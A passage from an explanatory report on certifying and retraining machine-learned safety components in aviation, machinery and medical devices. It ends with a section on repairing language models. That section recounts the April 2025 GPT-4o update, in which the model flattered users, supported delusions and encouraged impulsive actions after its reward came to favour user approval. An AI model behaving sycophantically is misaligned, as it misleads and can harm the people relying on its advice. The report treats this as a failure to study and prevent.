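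In a learned component, data partly replaces the low-level requirements used in ordinary software. Developers set quality criteria for the data, document how they collected and prepared it, and divide it into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between versions. They keep the test set for judging the finished model, since a model can do well on images that influenced its design and badly on others.

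Developers then move the trained model onto the aircraft's computer. They usually train it on powerful machines with software that is unsuitable for avionics, and the conversion can change the results slightly. When two answers have nearly equal scores, as they often do in ACAS Xu, a rounding difference can change which one the system selects. Developers must show that the installed version performs as well as the trained one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, testing the software and hardware items separately can't show this, so engineers have to check it after integration. DO-178C and its hardware counterpart then apply to the implementation as usual.

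The first issue would cover only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and only models that stay fixed in service. It would exclude reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), information security and human factors. It would also exclude levels A and B, for which the committee has not agreed on any guidance.

The committee has repeatedly missed its schedule. SAE members sent about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. There was no sign of a published version in December. EUROCAE expects the accompanying reports on use cases and reinforcement learning in June 2027.

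### What EASA and the FAA accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose to write general guidance before approving any applications. Its 2021 and 2024 concept papers set out objectives, which it calls learning assurance, for showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training. One objective is to give a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Developers must also be able to explain the model's behaviour well enough to investigate faults, and must record data while the model is in service.

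EASA will initially accept only components that are below levels A and B and were trained offline on labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a developer can't claim a lower level just because the network is part of a larger system. Until general rules exist, EASA handles applications through special conditions, such as *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which adds requirements for small aeroplanes.

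EASA also sorts applications by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with them, and level 3 systems perform advanced automation, possibly with no user present. These levels are separate from the DAL, because a fully automatic system could perform a task of little importance to safety, and a system that only advises the pilot could cause an accident if the pilot believed a wrong answer. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

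Binding European rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published a general proposal for level 1 and 2 systems in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had not responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. It plans a second proposal that adapts the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA had worried that ED-324 would not be ready in time to support this work.

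The FAA instead starts from individual applications. Under its 2024 roadmap, it keeps existing procedures unless they are clearly inadequate, and it prefers to start with less critical functions, such as advice at level D. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" models, which are fixed, from "learning" models, which keep changing, and the FAA will at first approve only fixed models. When an application raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in an issue paper.

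Neither authority's approach currently allows a learned component to perform a function as critical as an airliner's wheel brakes. The two agree less on how to assess learned components with less critical functions, so a manufacturer may have to prepare separate evidence for each.

### Learned functions close to approval

The documented case that is furthest along in the United States is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation.

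Collins described the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process to the FAA, and provided test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could satisfy its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say this shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network. But the issue paper is only an agreement about acceptable evidence, and does not permit installation of the finished product. The case is also relatively easy, because engineers can presumably run the original calculation to find the right altitude for any test input.

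Traffic detection from camera images is harder because there is no such calculation. Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed PilotEye, which supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment by spotting nearby aircraft and hazards such as birds and parachutes and alerting the pilot. AIN (2025) reports that the company sought level C approval from the FAA and EASA together.

In an old roadmap, Daedalean predicted that this approval would come in 2023, followed in 2024 by a level B system that could take control of the aircraft and land it in an emergency. In October 2025 AOPA, the American pilots' association, said PilotEye was still undergoing certification. EASA's AI programme manager had said that a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI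 System Certifications* that EASA had also considered a system that warns of runway overruns as a possible first approval. As of December 2026, neither authority appears to have announced that it has approved any of these products for flight.

### From an aircraft failure rate to a model's error rate

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to use an aircraft's safety requirements to calculate the accuracy that a model should be tested against. The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A network checks each camera image for a "No Entry" sign, and the system warns the crew if the network reports one in enough images. The full design can also brake automatically, but Pai's calculation covers only the warning.

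The pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign, so a failed warning counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the system allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight of that limit to missed signs. Pai assumes an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so he allows 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each, or one missed warning in 5,000 encounters.

An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots (15.4 m/s) covers 46 metres during a pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². If the sign is first recognisable on camera at 85 metres, the network has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect it. The system examines 12 images and warns the crew if the network detects the sign in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

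If p is the chance of a miss in each image and the misses are independent, the chance that the whole system misses the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

| Missed signs per image | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

The highest acceptable miss rate is 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. On these assumptions, a network that misses 10% of signs still gives a warning 99.995% of the time.

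The test must also be large enough to measure the miss rate accurately. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random samples is likely to stray from the true average:

number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the acceptable measurement error and δ the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at one in 1,000. This gives 26,393 images. The formula is pessimistic, and other statistical methods could justify a smaller test. It also shows how quickly the work grows, since measuring the error rate ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many images.

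The example assumes that the camera works, that no other object looks like the sign and that no data gets corrupted in transit. It also ignores false warnings. Its most important assumption is independence, which Pai acknowledges is false for the same reason that successive frames are a weak check in automatic emergency braking for cars.

Suppose that low sun makes the sign hard to see in 1% of encounters, and that the network misses it in 80% of the images from those encounters. If the network misses the sign in 9.3% of the images from other encounters, its average miss rate is still 10%. But it will fail to warn the crew in almost every encounter with low sun. That amounts to about 1% of all encounters, roughly 50 times the permitted rate.

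Pai answers that the calculation only sets requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic sequences of images. This is reasonable, but it makes the test much larger. By the calculation used earlier for brakes, showing with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than one sign in 5,000 takes about 15,000 encounters without a failure. At 12 images each, that is 180,000 images, which need to come from many airports and kinds of weather. Engineers could collect this many recordings for a minor function, but for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per encounter they would need about 30 million encounters.

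### Whether a sound process is enough

The committee begins its argument for certification by process by noting that a network with fixed weights is software that always gives the same output for the same input. A simple feedforward network, in which data passes through the layers once, also keeps no memory of earlier inputs and performs the same number of operations each time, so engineers can predict its running time more easily than that of many conventional programs. The committee considers a deployed model, like other software, to be either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

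Authorities also accept an ordinary program after testing a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, because they trust the process that produced it. Supporters of the draft can fairly say that a trained network undergoes more statistical testing than most programs. The draft also restricts the network's inputs, forbids learning in service and limits the harm a mistake can cause. For a small network with a precise specification, developers could add a proof like those researchers have produced for ACAS Xu.

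The comparison with ordinary software is the weak point, because reviewers of a conventional program can usually follow its logic between the tested cases and question any code that no requirement explains. A team that trains a network can follow every step of the process, keep perfect records and still not know what the network will do with an unusual combination of rain, glare and a partly hidden sign.

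Fixed weights don't help with new images, because they only make the network repeat its mistakes. The statistical tests give some evidence about performance on those images, but only if the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will see in service. Pai notes that engineers can estimate a model's error on new inputs but can't calculate it exactly, because they don't know the true distribution of those inputs.

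The FAA has similarly objected that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has proposed requirements for the deployed system's precision, its expected error and the confidence in that estimate, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the permitted inputs. It also wants to know how the model behaves outside its operating domain. SAE International and EUROCAE reply that their approach is based on performance too, and the draft does require tests of the trained model.

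These measurements would give an assessor better evidence than process records alone, but most still depend on representative data. That seems adequate for a traffic alert, which supplements the pilot's own lookout much as automatic emergency braking supplements the driver's. It would not be adequate for software that lands the aircraft by itself. The committee stops at level C, conceding that its process does not yet provide enough confidence for the most dangerous failures.

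### What a retrained model must repeat

Engineers who change conventional airborne software must first work out the consequences, as with brake software. EASA's guidance applies the same rule to learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that any change to the computer running the model, or to the development environment, requires an impact analysis to determine which objectives the developer must meet again.

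Suppose the developers of the sign detector add images taken in low sun and retrain it. Retraining could change its output for any image. The draft's steps, applied to this case, suggest the following division.

| Existing evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and requirements | Still valid, unless the failure revealed a missing requirement |
| Operating domain | Still valid if it already included low sun |
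| Data checks | Repeat for the new images and for the balance of the whole set |
| Training record | Replace |
| Accuracy and robustness tests | Repeat in full |
| Comparison of trained and installed versions | Repeat |
| Review of the program that runs the network | Still valid if only the weights have changed |
| Tests of the complete warning system | Repeat where the model's output affects the result |

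This is a lot of work for a few hundred new images, but much of it can be automated. The sign detector only gives warnings, so its output doesn't change what the camera records next. Engineers can save the 15,000 test encounters and replay them through each new version in a few hours. A network that steers the aircraft would change the images that follow, so recordings would be less useful and developers would need simulation or new trials.

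The saved encounters become less useful for testing each time developers use them. If engineers train the model on failures from the test set, they can no longer use those images to test how it handles something new. Even without training on the test images, trying 20 versions and keeping the one with the best test score favours a version that happens to suit those images. Developers who expect to retrain a model several times therefore need to keep some encounters unused for each later approval.

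Waymo did not need an authority's approval to send its school-bus correction to the fleet. An aircraft manufacturer under these rules would have to wait for approval, and the faulty version could stay in service during the assessment. For an advisory function at level C or D, the authority can usually have crews switch the function off and fly without it until the fix is approved.

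## Legal approval of learned safety components and of later retraining

Makers of industrial machines and medical devices need legal approval for some learned components, and the laws explicitly cover behaviour that changes after sale. From 20 January 2027, EU law will require an outside body to assess machine-learned parts that perform safety functions in machinery, if their behaviour is "self-evolving". In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device manufacturer's retraining in advance. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate for all learned components.

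### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers a driverless warehouse truck that brakes when its camera detects a person, but not a car's emergency braking, because it excludes motor vehicles. The regulation defines a safety function much as engineers do and allows a safety component to consist entirely of software.

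Manufacturers assess most machines themselves and then attach the CE mark. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that always need an outside assessor. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety ..." and systems with such behaviour that are built into a machine. For a built-in system, the outside assessor examines only that system, not the rest of the machine.

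The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025) lists three procedures from which the manufacturer can choose. In the first, which resembles type approval for brakes, the notified body examines a representative design and the manufacturer then checks that its products match it. In the second, the notified body approves the manufacturer's entire quality system. In the third, it inspects each machine individually.

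The regulation also gives criteria for adding categories to this list. A category must present a serious risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards (European standards that manufacturers can follow to show compliance) or uncertainty in the methods for assessing its risks. Learned components fit both of these conditions well, so the lack of agreed methods for assessing them is part of the reason the regulation requires outside assessment.

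A passage that IBF Solutions quotes from the regulation requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to include foreseeable hazards that could arise after sale from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. According to *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (Launer and Karrasch, 2026), such control systems must not move the machine outside a defined space or shift the limits of its safety functions, and they must record data about safety-related decisions. An assessor can check a fixed limit on movement whatever the network learns, as with the geofence for an unmanned aircraft. But these limits do not help the warehouse truck detect a person standing inside its permitted space.

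### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers frozen components, whose weights no longer change. Most learned components in service are frozen.

Recital 55, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, excludes software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The lawyers Launer and Karrasch conclude that a fully trained system that no longer develops is outside the two categories. *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (Metalltechnische Industrie, 2026), a presentation from the Austrian metal technology industry, cites the recital for the same conclusion. Payne's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* (2026) also distinguishes static navigation algorithms from those that keep updating themselves.

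Intertek (2025), which sells assessment services, takes the opposite view. It argues that a frozen network still behaves in ways that emerged from training and that nobody programmed, so the unpredictability that concerns regulators remains. On this reading, almost every learned safety component needs assessment by a notified body.

The recital's wording mostly favours the first reading. A frozen network cannot learn, but nobody programmed its function in the ordinary sense either. Gorenflos López, of the German machine builders' association VDMA, notes that many gradations are possible between the recital's two extremes and suggests that an official guide may settle the question. In 2025, the EU's machinery expert group was still preparing to set up the team that would write this guide (*MEG meeting minutes*, 2025).

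Intertek has the better engineering argument, because freezing the weights doesn't make them easier to review. Aviation authorities still require a full assessment of a frozen network. Under the narrow reading of the Machinery Regulation, freezing the weights would remove the network from the category that always needs outside assessment.

The narrow reading would exempt fewer products than it first appears to, because a second list in the regulation includes separately sold devices that detect the presence of people. Manufacturers may assess these themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and no such standard yet covers a learned detector. idw, a German science news service, reports that the missing standards will send more AI systems to outside assessors and that many experts want "self-evolving" clarified. The dispute therefore matters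 most for detectors that a manufacturer builds into its own machines. A frozen network might need a notified body if a supplier sells it as a separate safety device, but not if the truck maker develops and installs the same network itself.

### How the 2026 omnibus changed the rules

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, also imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include a safety component if the product containing it needs third-party assessment. A manufacturer of machinery with a learned safety component would have had to comply with both laws. In July 2026 an amending regulation known as the digital omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where product laws apply instead of most of the Act's own rules.

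The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring of products after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French workplace-safety organisation, says that a manufacturer should no longer need two separate assessments, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

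The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, so for up to 18 months notified bodies may have to assess learned safety components without the new AI requirements. During this time a manufacturer can follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will then presume that its product meets the requirements those standards cover. But these standards are late. In September 2025 the plan was to finish most of them between July and December 2026, and Gorenflos López expected most to take at least another year.

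The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards exist. It also advises them to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

### What TR 5469 offers an assessor

The most relevant international document is TR 5469, a technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC. It links learned components to IEC 61508. Its final draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), says that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it.

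TR 5469 classifies each application in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes how the AI affects the safety function. This table gives examples of the levels in a factory or warehouse.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network stops a truck when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network looks for signs that a safety valve is wearing out |
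| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the stopping rule, which then runs as ordinary software |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network steers the truck, and a conventional scanner stops it |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network counts parcels on a separate computer |

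The technology class describes how far engineers can assess the AI itself. In Class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula fitted to data might qualify if it follows a physical relationship that engineers already understand. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods for achieving them. In Class III, existing standards are not enough and engineers cannot identify such properties and methods.

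The difficult combination is A1 with Class III, where a component makes a safety decision and nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for that component. Level C is easier because the safety function doesn't depend on the network, although a badly trained network could make the scanner intervene more often. At level D, engineers mainly have to show that the isolation works.

An assessor still has to decide which class a network belongs in. A small collision-avoidance network with proofs of its specified properties might be in Class II. For a camera network that detects people, the class depends on whether the assessor thinks test images, simulation and monitoring make up for the missing specification. TR 5469 describes these kinds of methods, as well as diverse components and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. It doesn't give a test size or error rate that would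 determine the class.

TR 5469 advises particular caution about systems that continue to learn, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The Machinery Regulation names these same systems. A notified body can require the manufacturer to limit or pause the learning, but it has no accepted way to certify in advance the weights that further learning will produce.

### Ladkin's criticism and the successor to TR 5469

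Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469 relies on a description of AI that does not fit some of the oldest safety-critical uses of neural networks. According to TR 5469, an AI system often combines a model, which holds knowledge, with an algorithm that draws conclusions from it. The algorithm has no safety role of its own and resembles an ordinary software library, so engineers can often check it under IEC 61508.

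Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its aerodynamic controls, and its crew steered with engine thrust. NASA then fitted an MD-11 with a neural network that translated the pilot's normal control movements into changes in thrust. Engineers trained the network beforehand, but it kept adapting in flight. In such an aircraft the controller contains the network and sends commands directly to the engines or control surfaces. The controller is one of the main influences on safety, and nobody can treat it as a software library. Ladkin concludes that the report does not adequately address adaptive controllers.

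Ladkin also objects that TR 5469 does not define "model" or "algorithm". The final draft defines "AI model", but as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process, which is so broad that an assessor could not tell from it what to examine. He proposes asking whether questions about a model's subject have determinate answers, whether the model gets them right, and whether it can produce a chain of reasoning for each answer. For a component that other software queries, an assessor would then need to know which queries the software will send and whether the component's answers are accurate.

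Ladkin also points out that engineers would want a network to make the same decisions regardless of the order of the training data. He cites research by Ross Anderson's group, which found networks that don't. If the order can change the result, a record of the training data is not enough to reproduce the model, so a manufacturer has to preserve the weights and test the new ones after each retraining.

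TR 5469's classification arguably still works for the MD-11. The network made safety-relevant decisions automatically, which would put it at level A1 whether or not the report's diagram of AI fits it. TR 5469 also says only that AI is "often" built from a model and an algorithm, allowing for exceptions. Part of the criticism still stands, because an engineer who followed the report's advice on algorithms could check the wrong part of an adaptive controller.

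ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. They registered the first two, on requirements and guidance, in May 2024. The third gives examples of applications, and the vote on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A committee draft can still change substantially. BSI, the British standards body, says that specialists in AI and functional safety are writing the series together and that the scope has not changed.

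The change from a technical report to a technical specification matters because a specification can contain requirements that a manufacturer must meet to claim compliance, while TR 5469 contains only information. Ladkin notes, however, that courts tend to treat even informative standards documents as evidence of accepted practice, so a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore the report.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

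The FDA normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages retraining, because each new version could take months to reach hospitals. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission if it follows the plan.

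The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. The device must keep its intended use.
- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and distribute the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
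- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes could affect one another, and how the protocol will control the risks.

A plan resembles a small safety case for software that doesn't exist yet. The FDA reviews the procedure for producing and testing that software. The manufacturer cannot release a retrained version under the plan if it fails the tests. A change the plan doesn't cover may have to be submitted in the usual way.

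In February 2020, before the 2022 law, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart. It gives instructions for moving the probe and saves an image once the quality is high enough. The FDA later noted that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan to allow for future modifications. In one study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients, and 98.8% of the scans were good enough to judge the size of the heart's left ventricle. A cardiologist still interprets the images, so the software does not have to prevent harm by itself.

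Manufacturers rarely reported updating AI devices by retraining them before the FDA completed its guidance. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined updates to FDA-authorised devices. Manufacturers reported retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of the devices, and new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. These figures do not measure how well change control plans work.

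Wu and colleagues also tested models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to an X-ray with a collapsed lung than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At new hospitals, the models' AUC fell by up to 0.18. Retraining on images from the new hospital raised AUC there by up to 0.23, but performance at the original hospital then fell significantly. A protocol that tested only images from the new hospital would miss this drop, which is called drawdown.

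### Pass marks for a retrained version

How much protection a plan gives depends on its tests. Suppose, for illustration, that software finds 90% of collapsed lungs, and that engineers want to measure this share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. They need n X-rays of collapsed lungs, where

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) ≤ 0.02, so n ≥ 864.

If one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, the engineers would have to collect about 86,000 X-rays to find about 860 that do. A large hospital network could do this, but the engineers would need similar numbers for each group of patients or type of scanner they wanted to check separately. Even then, the test would only measure an error rate of about one in ten, which is far higher than integrity levels allow.

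Small losses can also accumulate. If a plan allows each version to detect a share of collapsed lungs two percentage points lower than the previous version did, ten updates could reduce that share from 90% to 70% without any version failing a test. The manufacturer should therefore compare each version with the one the FDA originally authorised, using data that represent current patients.

Repeated attempts are a problem here too, as with the aircraft sign detector. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unacceptable model 5% of the time. If engineers retrain and test 20 unacceptable models, the chance that at least one passes is

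1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

assuming the results are independent. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts. An assessor can check this before any retraining takes place, which is the main advantage of approving a plan in advance.

### Retraining under European law

The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

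The Machinery Regulation defines the term more narrowly. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. The change must also make further protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system.

| Law | Retraining planned in advance | Unplanned retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rules | No new submission if the manufacturer follows the authorised plan | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
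| AI Act | No new assessment if the original assessment covered it | New assessment if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| Machinery Regulation | Not a substantial modification | Substantial only if it raises risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary |

The last entry fits learned components poorly. Suppose the maker of the warehouse truck retrains the truck's detector without having planned to, and the new version misses more people in reflective clothing. The risk has increased, but the change might not count as a substantial modification, because the obvious remedy is to restore the old weights, which requires no guard. If a notified body examined the original design, the manufacturer would still have to report changes that could affect the design's compliance, but a manufacturer that assessed its own frozen network would have no outside body to report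 to.

The FDA's approach also differs from the AI Act's in who checks the plan. An FDA plan has no effect until the agency authorises it. Under the AI Act, a notified body would examine the planned changes to a medical device that needs outside assessment, but providers of many other high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessments. Since the omnibus, the AI Act's rule on predetermined changes doesn't apply directly to machinery, and the Commission doesn't have to carry it over.

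The omnibus could even discourage repairs. Lifts and medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, whose high-risk rules will apply to them from 2 August 2028. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting these rules until it makes a "significant change" to the design. The law doesn't specify whether new weights count as such a change. A manufacturer that discovers a weakness in its detector might therefore hesitate to retrain it, because it could then have to bring the whole system into compliance.

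### What an approval establishes

A notified body's certificate means the assessor found that the product meets the law's requirements. FDA authorisation means the agency weighed the device's benefits against its risks and considers it reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. Neither measures how often the learned component fails dangerously.

Suppose the truck's detector must meet SIL 2. By the earlier calculation, the manufacturer would need three million failure-free hours to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. A hundred trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would take five years to accumulate them. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every year, no version will accumulate more than 600,000 hours. That is only enough to show a failure rate below 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1, unless the manufacturer can justify counting the hours from earlier versions.

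Developers of ordinary safety software don't prove its failure rate this way either, but assessors have an accepted process for judging it. They have no such process yet for learned components, because TR 5469 sets no requirements and TS 22440 is unfinished. A notified body can check the training data, the tests and the monitoring plans, and may well find serious mistakes, but it has no established method for deciding from those findings whether the component meets SIL 2.

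The law can therefore allow a learned safety component before anyone can show that it meets a high integrity level. This is reasonable for some medical devices, because a doctor checks the result and patients benefit from earlier access. A truck that has to stop by itself has no such check. Its manufacturer can avoid much of the difficulty by using a conventional laser scanner for the stopping function and using the network only to steer and to slow down early. The network would then be at usage level C. It would not need the outside assessment that the regulation requires for self-evolving components, because it would not perform a safety function.

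## Repairing general-purpose language models

A warehouse truck's detector has one task, and its manufacturer can describe the buildings where it will work. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT have no such limits. People ask the same model to write software, explain a blood test and comment on a plan to leave a marriage. Developers often retrain these models but find them harder to repair reliably than any other learned component. An assessor would also find them harder to certify.

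### Behaviour without a complete specification

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous amount of writing, from which it learns to predict how a text continues. The result is a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company post-trains a base model on examples of ideal responses, then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

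OpenAI also publishes a description of the behaviour it wants, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The reply "That is an excellent plan" can be a good one, but it is harmful if the plan is ruinous. Engineers therefore can't check for sycophancy the way they check a stopping distance, because they have to judge the plan as well as the reply.

The operating domain is just as open, and users can widen it without any change to the model. OpenAI found in 2025 that people had started to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Waymo could respond to trouble in construction zones by taking its cars off freeways, but there is no similarly clear boundary between safe and dangerous conversations. The model also uses the same billions of weights for every kind of question, so a change meant for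 one subject can affect all the others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon reported that the updated model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI later wrote that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

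The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation illustrates how harmless changes can add up to a fault. Suppose the total reward is

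R = (1 − w) × P + w × U,

where P is the main signal, U is the users' approval and w is the weight given to approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer's lead is then 0.3 − 0.7w. If one change raises w from 0 to 0.15, the honest answer still leads by 0.195. If three changes each add 0.15, the flattering answer leads by 0.015, and training starts to favour flattery.

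OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered, so its diagnosis is less precise than Toyota's for the Prius.

### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the updated model to a small number of users in a comparison with the existing version, and they liked it.

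None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. The user comparison was especially unlikely to reveal the fault because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win good ratings. The flattery that made the model worse for its users would therefore improve its results in the test.

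Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

### Why OpenAI restored the old version

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm without altering any weights. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

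Restoring old weights brings back a model that millions of people have already used, much as a mechanic restores a brake by fitting a pad of the approved type. Retraining would have produced a third model with unknown faults, and OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy. Restoring the old weights also discarded whatever improvements the update contained. This remedy works only for a new fault, because if every earlier version has the same weakness, there is no good version to restore.

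OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception, hallucination and personality block a release even when the measurements looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it planned to change its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy. A test for sycophancy should catch a repeat of the same fault, but not a different one that nobody has thought to measure.

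### Changing selected weights directly

Researchers can also edit a model's weights by calculation instead of retraining it. Suppose a model gives the wrong city for a company's headquarters. Inside the network, the question produces a list of signals k, and a layer with weights W turns these into an output Wk. If the researchers know which output v would lead to the right city, the smallest change to the layer that produces it is

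W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The edited layer gives exactly v for this input. For another input with signals j, the output shifts by s times the intended correction, where s = (k·j)/(k·k) measures how much the two sets of signals overlap. If s is zero, the edit has no effect on that input. In practice a layer handles far more inputs than it has independent directions, so most pairs overlap slightly.

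Small overlaps matter when edits accumulate. Suppose every edit has an overlap of 0.02 with some unrelated question, and all the corrections are the same size. If the resulting shifts point in random directions, the total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits. A hundred edits then move the unrelated output by about 20% of one full correction, and 2,500 edits move it by about 100%. If the shifts all point the same way, 50 edits move it by 100%. Later edits can also disturb earlier ones. Engineers can limit this by requiring each new edit to preserve the earlier corrections, as in provable repair.

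Even an edit without side effects may correct too little. After researchers change the city a model gives for a company, the model may still name the old country when asked where the company pays tax. Sycophancy is even harder to edit this way because it is a tendency across many conversations rather than one wrong answer.

### Automated repair of ten failures

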